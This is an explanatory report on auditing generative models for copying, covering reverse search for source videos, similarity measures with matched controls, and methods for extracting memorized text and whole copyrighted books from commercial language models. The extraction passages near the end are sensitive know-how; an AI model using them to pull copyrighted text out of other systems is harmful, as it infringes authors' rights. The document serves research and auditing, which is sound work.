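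The only good measurement of frame search comes from misinformation research. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, made 222 misleading videos by editing real YouTube footage or inserting AI-generated material into it. They took 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, searched each one with Google Lens and kept the top ten results per frame. The original video appeared among these results, up to 160 per misleading video, only 26% of the time.

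Text searches worked better than Lens when the strongest models wrote them. Yu and colleagues had AI models look at the frames, write a YouTube query, check the video it returned and try again, up to six times. GPT-5.5 found the source 60% of the time, and the weakest model found it 23% of the time. They explain that Lens succeeds when a frame matches a thumbnail, a cover image or another picture on a web page, but that search engines don't reliably index the frames inside a video.

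More searching can also make the results worse. For one test video, the researchers replaced three instructors' faces in a first-aid film. With six rounds of searching, the AI system found the original film and identified all three swaps. With eight, it also found an unrelated first-aid tutorial, treated the differences between the tutorial and the test video as evidence, and identified only one swap. Aligning the two videos in time would have shown that they had no footage in common.

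The 26% figure is probably too optimistic for an AI demo, because the test videos still contained much of their original footage, while a video model generates every frame new. A word search may also do worse, because an invented scene has no named event to look up. No published study seems to have measured how often either kind of search finds the source of a fully generated clip.

Coverage is poor partly because there is so much video. At one frame per second, a million hours of video comes to 3.6 billion images, and YouTube alone holds far more than a million hours. TikTok and other social platforms limit what outside crawlers may collect, and streaming services keep films behind a subscription. YouTube has a matching system, Content ID, but it compares uploads with files that rightsholders have registered, and outsiders can't use it to search.

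### Copied movement and staging

A generated clip can copy a scene from a film without matching any of its frames. For example, a film's camera might circle a table while one man stands up and another turns away. A generated clip might repeat the camera's path, the timing and the actors' positions, but show two women in a spaceship. A fingerprint search using stills from the clip would find nothing, because the room and the people are different, and an embedding search would return other spaceships. Both searches compare still images, so they miss the copied motion.

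In October 2026 two videographers and a parkour athlete accused the rapper A$AP Rocky of copying their work with AI. The video in dispute is "Shroom Clouds" (Stereogum, *A$AP Rocky Accused Of Plagiarizing Part Of AI-Assisted "Shroom Clouds" Video*, 2026). The three point to specific shots and sequences of movement that they say came from their footage (gen-ai.news, *Videographers Claim ASAP Rocky Used AI to Rip Off Their Work*, 2026). The people who filmed and performed a sequence are well placed to recognize it, and an auditor without their help might not know where to look.

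Even if the accusation is right, it is weak evidence about any model's training data, because whoever made the video could have given the software the original footage as a reference. An auditor would need the prompts and uploaded files to check whether that happened.

After finding a suspected source, the auditor can compare the two videos shot by shot, checking how long each shot lasts, where the camera starts and ends, and when each person moves. A close match across several shots in the same order is much stronger evidence of copying than one shared camera move, since many films contain a slow push towards a face.

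### The Washington Post's test of Sora

In September 2025 the Washington Post used Sora's outputs to investigate what OpenAI had trained it on. OpenAI had said only that it combined "publicly available and licensed data", according to the Post article quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI won't say whose content trained its video tool*.

The reporters made hundreds of videos. Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*, which quotes the article at length, reports that in dozens of tests the clips closely resembled existing material, including the Netflix show *Wednesday*, the game *Minecraft* and the animated logos of Warner Bros. and DreamWorks. Other clips carried the logos or watermarks of the National Basketball Association, TikTok and Twitch. Most of the similar scenes came from basic requests such as "universal studios intro". According to Gizmodo,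 the *Wednesday* clip matched the show down to the lettering and had a lead who looked like the actress Jenna Ortega.

The Post seems to have judged the resemblance by eye, with help from AI researchers. The long extracts on Slashdot include no similarity score and no count of the prompts that failed. One of the researchers, Joanna Materzynska of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said, "The model is mimicking the training data. There's no magic." An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company trains on publicly available data in a way consistent with fair use, and has safeguards against replicating that material. Netflix and Twitch said they had no partnership to supply OpenAI with training content. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, according to a later Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

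Someone who names a film studio's opening sequence in a prompt is asking for a copy of it, so some resemblance is expected. The commentary *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* makes this objection to an earlier kind of test, in which the AI critic Gary Marcus generated an image of Nintendo's Mario. It argues that such an image proves only that the model had trained on Mario, which nobody doubted.

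The objection is fair, but the test can still give good evidence that some version of the material was in the training data. The words "universal studios intro" don't describe the shape of the lettering or the order in which things appear on screen. If the clip gets such details right and the user uploaded no reference, those details almost certainly came from training. The test can't identify the file or how OpenAI obtained it, because people upload trailers, recordings and fan edits to many sites without permission, as the Post pointed out.

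Naming something in a prompt does not guarantee a copy. When reporters at The Markup asked leading video generators for specific dances, none of the videos showed the requested dance, according to *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026). A model may reproduce the look of a show but not a sequence of dance steps.

Prompts that only hint at a film give even weaker results. For *Here's What Happened When We Prompted Sora With Taglines From Oscar-Winning Documentaries*, Shirin anlen and Katerina Cizek gave Sora the taglines of six films and showed the 15-second clips to a panel of seven people from the documentary field. The panel saw generic men in offices, a bulldozer that lost its shovel and an octopus with the wrong number of arms. Nobody identified a shot from the films, although the filmmaker Ra'anan Alexandrowicz described trying to work out whether he had seen one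 camera movement before. A tagline gives little information about how a film looks, so this was an easy test to pass.

The Post's prompts don't show whether the model copies when nobody asks it to, which is more relevant to a demo. To test that, an auditor would have to run the demo's own prompt many times, along with prompts that describe the scene without naming a work, and report every result. Nobody can do this now with the public version of Sora, because OpenAI closed it on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company intends to bring it back, but a new version may have different training data.

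### Later tests and current models

Journalists had run such tests before the Post did. In 2024 Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen got Midjourney, an image generator, to produce images close to film stills. TechCrunch got Sora to produce clips that looked like *Super Mario Bros.* and like real game streamers, as Futurism recounts. When Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, one of the prompts at issue was "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", according to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). Midjourney argues that its tool learns patterns from its training material, as an artist would, and does not regurgitate it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. The case was still going on in July 2026, when Grant (2026) reported on a dispute over evidence.

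After OpenAI released Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, it added filters to block copyrighted characters, but they didn't catch everything. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* describes an accurate recreation of the Nintendo game *Animal Crossing: New Leaf* and a clip that looked and sounded as if it came from the cartoon *American Dad*. The article argues that Sora could make such videos only because it was trained on the originals. That inference is reasonable for detail this specific, subject to the Post's caveat about who uploaded the material.

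The strongest evidence on current video models comes from an October 2026 test by VN.ai, a startup that sells copyright checks on generative AI. It tested 15 popular models, including ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.5. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian report on the findings, says that all 15 produced protected characters at least once when the prompt did not name them. Midjourney v8.1 did so most often. Seedance improved markedly after Hollywood studios sent ByteDance formal demands to stop.

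Leaving out the names makes this a better test than asking for a character directly, since the model has to supply the character itself. But a prompt can describe a character closely without naming it, and with many prompts, a model can meet the "at least once" standard even if it rarely produces a character. The report gives rates of 37% for Midjourney and 55% for the video model MiniMax H3, but these count scenes that could embarrass a character's owner, such as violence or drug use, rather than copying. VN.ai also has a commercial interest in finding problems. A familiar character in a new scene is not a near-copy of any one shot, so the result is better evidence about what the models trained on than about whether a given clip is new.

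### Weighing a match and an empty result

When a search finds a possible source, anyone can compare the two works. TinEye has a tool that switches between the query and the match, and it can sort results by the date its crawler first found them. That date is only a starting point, because the crawler may reach an old page late. Popular demos also spread fast, so the auditor must confirm that the supposed source appeared before the demo and is not a repost of it. The next section covers similarity measures for judging whether the two are close enough to count as a copy.

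A search that finds nothing barely changes the odds that a clip has a source on YouTube. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a source at 50%, and the search finds a source 26% of the time when one exists, as Lens did for Yu and colleagues. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 43%, which is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.50). With the 60% rate of the best word search, it falls to 29%. Both figures are correct only if a generated copy is as easy to find as an edited one, and it is probably harder, so the true change is probably smaller.

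An auditor can test how often the search finds the source of a redrawn video. They take a dozen videos of the same kind as the demo that are known to be online, have a video model redraw a few seconds of each, and run the same search on the results. If the search finds only two of the 12 sources, an empty result for the demo is weak evidence that it wasn't copied.

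## Measuring whether an image or clip is a copy

When a search turns up a possible source, the auditor must decide whether one picture is a near-copy of the other. Often a glance is enough. For doubtful pairs, or for thousands of pairs, auditors use software to score each pair, usually by pixel distance, general embedding similarity or a copy-detection score. Unrelated pictures can score as copies on any of these measures, so each needs matched controls.

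### Pixel distance

Pixel distance compares two pictures point by point. With brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the software takes the difference at each pixel, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root:

distance = √(sum of squared differences / number of pixels)

If a picture has four pixels with brightness 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, a copy that is 0.05 brighter everywhere is at a root-mean-square distance of 0.05 from it. The mirror image is at distance 0.51, which makes it a worse match than a plain grey rectangle of brightness 0.5, at distance 0.25.

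Plain pictures cause false alarms in real audits too. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated about a million images with models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Nearly all the outputs within 0.05 of a training image were blue skies or green landscapes.

They fixed this by dividing the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest, so a low result means the nearest image is unusually close. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about as far from many others, which gives 0.06 / 0.03 = 2. A copy was slightly further from its source, at 0.07, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. If the 50 nearest average 0.2, the result is 0.07 / 0.1 = 0.7. With this measure the team found copies of 1,280 training images, 2.5% of the collection.

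Researchers still use a simple distance test for copying. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) counts an output as memorized if it is less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from its second nearest. None of the outputs tested in the paper met that standard, but 19 of 10,000 real test photographs from CIFAR-10 did, because the collection contains near-duplicates. An auditor who found 19 such matches among 10,000 generated images would therefore have no evidence of copying. The rule also misses copies of any picture that appears twice in the training set, because the two nearest distances are then equal.

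### Embeddings and copy-detection scores

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines use to find similar pictures, can also be used to score how similar two pictures are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

General-purpose embeddings mostly capture what a picture shows. They often come from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions. When Nasr and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got an unmistakable portrait, but it was more than 0.3 in pixel distance from every training image. CLIP would probably rate it close to many photographs of Obama, even though the model had learned what he looks like rather than copied one of them.

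A copy-detection score comes from a network trained to recognise altered copies. The standard one is SSCD, introduced by a team at Meta in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022). The team made two altered versions of each training photograph by flipping, cropping, recolouring or blurring it, adding text or emoji, or mixing in part of another photograph. They then adjusted the network until it gave similar numbers to versions of the same photograph and dissimilar numbers to different photographs. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source, so two photographs of the Eiffel Tower taken from the same spot are not copies of each other.

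*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared ten networks, including CLIP and SSCD, on several kinds of matching, scoring each out of 100 for how high it ranked the correct matches. At finding photographs of the same Paris building, CLIP scored 69 and SSCD 46. An auditor looking for copies needs a network that can find pictures containing an object or background cut out of another picture, and at that SSCD scored 67 and CLIP 20.

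A score for the whole picture can still miss a collage. If a generated image takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, it can't be very close to both photographs, because they have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also split each list of numbers into chunks, compared the chunks separately and kept the highest similarity.

An auditor needs a cut-off score to decide what counts as a copy. The SSCD team recommends 0.75 in the notes to its published code. At that cut-off, 90% of the flagged pairs in one benchmark were true copies. In that benchmark, one query image in five had a true copy in the collection. Where copies are rarer, a larger share of the flagged pairs will be false alarms.

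### Copies in Stable Diffusion and Imagen

The best-known evidence that image generators copy comes from two studies of Stable Diffusion. Outsiders could check Stable Diffusion for copying because its training images came from LAION, a public list of captioned pictures on the web. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps.

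Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 random captions from LAION and used SSCD to find the closest training image to each output. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, and many of these contained clear copies. Some repeated only a background. When a prompt included the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print", the same sofa from a LAION picture appeared about 20% of the time. None of the 9,000 outputs matched the picture whose caption had served as the prompt, so an auditor who compared each output only with that picture would have found no copies. The true rate was probably higher than 1.88%, because the team searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data.

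They also measured how similar the training images were to each other. Models trained on 300 or 3,000 photographs of celebrities produced blatant copies. The outputs of a model trained on the full set of 30,000 were no closer to the training photographs than those photographs were to each other. Scores also varied by subject. Pictures of theatre curtains look alike whoever makes them, and they got the highest scores, along with peacocks and bananas, in a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by subject. The team found no copies from that model.

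Captions from the training data can trigger copying, so in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) the same team tried prompts from real users. They generated 100,000 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared them with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the total. About 1.2% of the outputs had a similarity score above 0.5, though some of these were false alarms caused by simple textures.

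Carlini et al. set a stricter standard and looked for the worst cases. They took the 350,000 images that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption. Each picture started from different random noise, so the results should have varied. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the team suspected that the model had memorized an image. Shared grey backgrounds made many unrelated pictures look alike, so the team divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures by the matching tiles that differed most.

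Among the 175 million outputs, the researchers confirmed copies of 94 training images using a pixel-distance cutoff of 0.15, and 109 in total when people also judged by eye. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on the same scale. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data, but the researchers had deliberately chosen repeated images to test.

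The same method found 23 copies among the 1,000 most repeated images in the training data of Imagen, a Google model that the public could not use. The team concluded that Imagen memorized more than Stable Diffusion. Their main comparison is uneven, because they tried only the most repeated images for Imagen and a much longer list for Stable Diffusion. A second experiment, on unusual images, supports their conclusion better. They extracted three of 500 from Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Each of the three appeared only once in Imagen's training data.

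### Content and motion in video

A clip can copy what a scene looks like, how things move in it, or both. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (Rahman, Perera and Patel, 2024) used an early measure that joined the SSCD numbers of all of a clip's frames into one list, then compared the lists of different clips. In one dataset, cropped copies scored 0.90 and rotated ones 0.86, while unrelated clips scored 0.08. But a clip that copies a single shot, or copies the scenery and changes the action, can get a low score because most of its frames don't match.

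In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) score content and motion separately. For content, they compare every frame of the generated clip with every frame of the source and keep the highest SSCD score. They count the content as copied if that score is above 0.4. The content score also works when the source is a single photograph.

The motion score uses optical flow, which is a set of arrows showing where each point in a frame moves by the next frame. The software compares the arrows at the same position in both clips. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0 and opposite arrows score −1. The software averages these scores over the frame and over three consecutive pairs of frames, then keeps the highest average. A result above 0.5 counts as copied motion. Colours and objects don't affect the score, so a flag and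 a bedsheet that ripple the same way can match.

Two clips that pan in the same direction would match perfectly even if neither is a copy, because every arrow in a pan points the same way. So the team ignores frames in which nearly all arrows share a direction, and frames in which almost nothing moves. To test the scores, they had people label 1,000 clips as copied or not. Given one copied and one uncopied clip, the motion score ranked the copied one higher 97% of the time with those frames ignored and 76% with them included. The content score did so 99.5% of the time.

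The filter should still miss some camera moves. In a slow push towards a face, the arrows spread out from the centre, so the filter would not remove them, and two unrelated pushes would score close to 1. Mirroring causes the opposite error, a missed copy, because it reverses every sideways arrow. An auditor should therefore also run the motion score on a flipped version of the clip.

The team then gave four video models the 500 captions whose videos were repeated most in WebVid-10M, a public set of captioned clips used to train all four. They also tested RaMViD, which generates clips without a prompt.

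| Model | Outputs above the content cut-off | Outputs above the motion cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18% | 33% |
| LaVie | 20% | 25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 4% | 19% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 4% | 23% |
| RaMViD | 45% | 24% |

The rates for the first four models are close to a worst case, because the captions were chosen to trigger copying. But LaVie and both VideoCrafter models also trained on private videos, which outsiders could not check. ModelScope copied still images too, in 15% of its outputs for prompts known to trigger copying in image models.

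### Cut-offs without error rates

These studies use cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.75 to separate copies from coincidences. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, object that such cut-offs come without a false-positive rate. To calculate that rate, an auditor has to know what scores a model that copied nothing would produce. Majhi and Bagchi propose one test for a whole model and another for a single image.

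The test for a whole model needs held-out images, which are real images that the model did not train on. Ideally, the developer splits one collection of images at random and trains on only one part.

1. Count the outputs that are near-duplicates of a training image, and subtract the number that are near-duplicates of a held-out image.
2. Shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real images and count again.
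3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and use the rank of the true result among the shuffled ones as its p-value.

If the model's outputs don't depend on which images it trained on, shuffling the "training" and "held-out" labels should make no difference. Suppose there are 100 training and 100 held-out images, and the model has reproduced five different images, all from the training half. If the labels were arbitrary, all five would fall in the training half about 3% of the time. For ten images, the chance is less than one in 1,000.

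The standard data-copying test, which Casey Meehan and colleagues published in 2020, checks whether outputs lie closer to the training images than held-out images do. If they do, the test reports copying. It involves no shuffling. But a model that has never seen the training images can also meet this criterion by producing only very typical pictures. Majhi and Bagchi show this with points drawn from a bell curve and a "model" that never saw the training points and drew its own from a narrower bell curve. The standard test reported copying with a score of −9.8, where anything below about −1.6 counts as significant. The label-swap test found no sign of copying, with a p-value of 0.91.

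They then tested 29 small image generators. Four copied heavily, and every method flagged them. Another 24 copied at most six of 500 outputs, but the standard test flagged 10 of these. The label-swap test flagged seven when it counted how many outputs had a training image as their nearest neighbour, and none when it counted only near-duplicates. Flagging the seven was not strictly an error, since their outputs did lean towards their training images, but they copied few or none of those images. An auditor who wants to detect copies should therefore count near-duplicates.

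The label-swap test is exact only if the split was random. Stable Diffusion has no random split, so Majhi and Bagchi used training images that the model had not memorized as stand-ins. One of their checks suggested that these didn't match well.

### Testing one image against controls

To test a single image, Majhi and Bagchi generate several pictures from its caption and take the median SSCD similarity between those pictures and the image. They do the same for control images that the model has not memorized, using each one's own caption, and then compute a rank p-value for the tested image.

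A generated image can be closer to the suspected source than to random images without being a copy. A caption describes its own picture, so an image generated from "a red barn in the snow" will be closer to the photograph with that caption than to most photographs, even if that photograph was not in the training data. When Majhi and Bagchi used this comparison on 2,365 control images, they got 596 false discoveries, a quarter of the total.

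Pooling one output from each of many captions is also a mistake, because some captions reliably lead to closer matches than others and the median of a mixed pool hides that variation. This made the controls' scores look a third as spread out as they were, so the audit flagged too many images.

The correct version of the audit used 300 control captions with 12 outputs each. It tested 61 images that earlier researchers had identified as memorized by Stable Diffusion v1.4 and confirmed by reverse image search. The audit certified 36 of them at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that on average no more than 5% of the certified images should be wrong, or about two of the 36. In a check that repeatedly treated 61 of the controls as suspects, the audit certified at least one of them in only 0.01% of trials.

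The old rule, which counted an image as copied if any output scored above 0.5, did fairly well by comparison, flagging 39 of the 61 and only one of the 2,365 controls. But nobody could have known this without running the controls, and a cut-off that works for one model and one kind of picture may fail for another. A median detects images that the model usually reproduces, while a maximum detects ones it reproduces now and then. When Majhi and Bagchi ranked each image's maximum against the controls' maximums, the audit certified about 46. A demo is often the best of many outputs, so an auditor of a demo should use the maximum as well as the median.

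The audit is small enough for an outsider to run. With 100 control captions and two outputs per caption, it certified about 35 images, nearly as many as the full version. It can still fail if the auditor compares the outputs with the wrong picture. Stable Diffusion 2 often copies a template that many training images share, such as one room photographed with different floors. When Majhi and Bagchi compared each output only with the picture that matched its caption, the audit certified none of 164 images, although three quarters of the outputs scored above 0.5 against some picture in the set. An auditor who finds one likely source should also look for other training images that share its template.

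### Why an average can hide copies

Developers sometimes report an average similarity to show that their model doesn't copy. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to generate an image in one step, using models trained on the 1.28 million images in ImageNet. The team used CLIP to measure how similar each generated image was to its closest training image, then averaged these similarities. The average was 0.850 for generated images and 0.890 for real photographs that the model had not seen. Since the generated images were, on average, less similar to the training set than new photographs were, the team concluded that the model was not memorizing.

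The comparison with unseen photographs is a good control and makes wholesale copying very unlikely, but it can't rule out a few copies. Suppose 100 of 10,000 generated images were exact copies, each with a similarity of 1, and the rest averaged 0.8485. The overall average would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.8485 = 0.850, the same as the reported figure. If the other images averaged 0.850, more than a quarter of the batch could be exact copies before the overall average reached 0.890.

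The average score also changes for reasons unrelated to copying. A rival model, SiT, scored 0.845 at one guidance setting and 0.870 at a stronger one, which pushed its images closer to what the label suggests. An auditor looking for copies needs the highest scores. If the top 100 scores among the generated images are far above the top 100 among an equal number of unseen photographs, copying is the likely reason, and people can check those 100 pairs by eye. CLIP would be a poor choice for scoring the pairs, because two different photographs of the same bird can score very high.

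### What works when the training set is closed

Majhi and Bagchi say that their audit needs the training images, but the calculation for a single suspected picture uses only that picture, a caption, some controls and a model that accepts prompts. An outsider who can query the model can therefore test a picture found by reverse image search. For controls, the auditor can use similar pictures newer than the training data, and write all the captions in the same style.

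The auditor should run this test on newly generated outputs and exclude the demo. The search found the suspected source among billions of pictures because it resembled the demo, so the two are bound to be similar. If the public can't use the model, the demo is the only output available, and the controls have to go through the same search. The auditor could take 99 new photographs of similar subjects, search for each one with the same engines, and score it against its best match. If the demo is closer to its best match than any of the 99 photographs is to its own, the p-value is 0.01.

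A high p-value is weak evidence that the model has not memorized the picture. The audit of Stable Diffusion used prompts known to trigger copying, but an auditor's own caption may lack the phrase that triggers it, as "Canvas Wall Art Print" did for the sofa.

Outsiders cannot estimate how often a closed model copies overall. Somepalli and colleagues could report 1.88% only because they had some of the training images to compare with. An outsider could compare a closed model's outputs with an open collection, but would miss every copy whose source is not in it. Outsiders cannot run the label-swap test either, because it requires knowing which images the model trained on. A lab could run it by holding back a random share of its images before training, and could publish the result without releasing any images.

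## Extraction: getting a model to reproduce what it has memorized

If a search finds a likely source for a demo, an auditor can try to get the model to reproduce it from memory. This needs only query access, although token probabilities make the test far more sensitive. A match is weak evidence until the auditor has run the same test on matched controls.

### The basic procedure

Researchers usually work with passages of 100 tokens, or about 75 words.

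1. Take a passage from the suspected source and split it in half.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens as its prompt.
3. Let the model write the next 50 tokens.
4. Compare them with the real second half.

To test whether a model has memorized the lecture notes from 2009, the auditor would prompt it with the first half of a paragraph and check whether it produces the second half. This works best on models that just continue the text they are given. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that chatbots tend to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it, so an auditor has to ask them for the continuation.

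The probability that a model writes a particular ending is the product of the probabilities of the ending's tokens, each one given the text before it. If an ending has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.68. The probability falls quickly as endings get longer. A model writes a 50-token ending 61% of the time if each token has probability 0.99, but only 0.5% of the time if each has probability 0.9.

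An auditor who can see token probabilities can feed in the whole passage and multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the second half. The product is the probability that the model would continue the first half with exactly that text, so the auditor doesn't have to generate anything.

### Greedy decoding and repeated sampling

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answers vary. Most extraction studies have made one attempt with greedy decoding, which can miss memorized text.

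Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open-weight model. Greedy decoding correctly reproduced the first 36 tokens of the ending of a training passage. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose another, and the rest of the text diverged from the original. If it had chosen the correct token there, it would have got all the others right too. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the complete ending with probability 16.2%.

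The chance of seeing an ending at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the probability of getting it in one attempt. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.162, ten attempts produce the Pythia passage at least once 83% of the time, and 17 attempts do so 95% of the time. Someone who tried greedy decoding once would have concluded that the passage couldn't be extracted.

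### From the first studies to whole books

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the first study of extraction from large language models in 2021. They looked for text to which the model gave a high probability. As Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) recount in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, this turned up many false alarms, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" over and over. A model can predict such strings without having memorized them, so Carlini's team kept only text that was much more probable than a smaller model or a file-compression program would suggest.

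In 2023, in a separate study from their work on copied images, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted text from ChatGPT. They collected the model's outputs and searched for them in a large body of web text, rather than starting from a suspected source. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and the longest was slightly over 4,000 characters.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave a model the opening sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text.

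They scored each output by its near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that it reproduces in long, nearly exact stretches. Software first finds runs of words that match the book in the same order. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and drops any that are still shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and drops any shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book.

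A model can retell parts of a story and still score 0% on recall if its wording is different. When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it described a pale shape among the trees and a tall, gaunt figure. Both are in the novel, but GPT-4.1 worded them differently, and its recall was 0%.

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching stretch | Cost of the continuation requests |
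|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Safeguards in the four products affected how much text each one returned. The researchers also used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that extracted the most, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorized. *Harry Potter* also isn't typical of the books tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, including *1984* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

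As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended. None of the models could continue its opening even roughly. With only one control book, the rank formula can't give a p-value below 0.5. But the matches with the other books are too long for chance to be a plausible explanation. A model that writes 6,000 consecutive words of a novel almost exactly has seen that novel, or large parts of it, in some form.

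### Why a match proves little by itself

Most matches in an audit will be much shorter than that. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* shows how easily a match can mislead when it is short or when the prompt makes it likely.

The extreme case is a prompt that contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues tried this with 3,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B and 3,000 passages written later. The chat version of the model repeated 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second. Someone who tested only the first group might have reported a 70% extraction rate, although the model was copying the prompt.

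A published method had a similar flaw. It uses software to search for a prompt that makes a model produce a given text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly modified version on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The software found a 14-token prompt for this 17-token line. It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training. The second prompt contained several of Brunson's words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario".

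The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but the test can't show that, because it also succeeds on a sentence the model has never seen.

### Setting the threshold with matched controls

Cooper and colleagues used ordinary prompts to measure the problem. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data, drawn from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 or the next 50 exactly.

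| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the training rate | 24% | about 5% |

The floor comes from the formula for the rank p-value. The model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls at 10 tokens, which gives (91 + 1) / (5,000 + 1) = 1.84%. So about 24% of the 377 apparent extractions are false positives, meaning that predictability alone would produce that many, but this calculation can't identify which ones. A 10-token ending may be something like "is a species of beetle in the family Cerambycidae", which a good model can complete even for a beetle that never appeared in its training data.

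At 50 tokens, the floor came from a single control passage. The researchers found that this passage contained text from before the cutoff, so the true floor is lower.

An even shorter ending is a poor test of memorization. With just one token to guess, the model was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes-or-no result. Cooper and colleagues also calculated the probability that the model would produce each ending when sampling each token from the 40 most probable, which let them choose a false-positive rate in advance. To hold that rate at 0.1% with 5,000 controls, they multiplied 0.001 by 5,001, rounded down to 5, and used the fifth-highest control score as the threshold. A passage counted as memorized only if it scored above the threshold.

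The threshold was 0.95 for 10-token endings and 0.0000089 for 50-token endings. A 10-token ending that the model would write nine times out of ten therefore fails the test, while a 50-token ending that it would write once in 100,000 tries passes. The 50-token threshold is so low because the model almost never writes unseen text of that length word for word. About 90% of the 50-token control endings had a probability of exactly zero under this decoding rule, because at least one of their tokens was not among the model's top 40.

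The team also detected more memorization with the longer endings. After subtracting the false-positive rate, it counted 2.64% of the training passages as memorized with 50-token endings and 1.06% with 10-token endings.

The method depends on good controls, and Cooper and colleagues identify two ways controls can fail. First, a control may contain text that the model saw in training. They found 12 such passages among their 5,000, even though all dated from 2024. These passages raise the threshold and hide memorization. At the strictest setting, removing them increased the measured rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Second, the controls may be harder to predict than the passage being tested. This makes the threshold too low and produces false alarms, so it is the more dangerous error for an auditor who wants to accuse someone of copying.

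### Memorized text that sampling can't reach

For a single book, Cooper and colleagues used a different control, a later book by the same author. They paired *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*, and did the same for books by Suzanne Collins, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Joseph Finder. They scored every 50-token stretch of each book, given the 50 tokens before it. They set the threshold at the control book's highest score, rounded up to the next power of ten.

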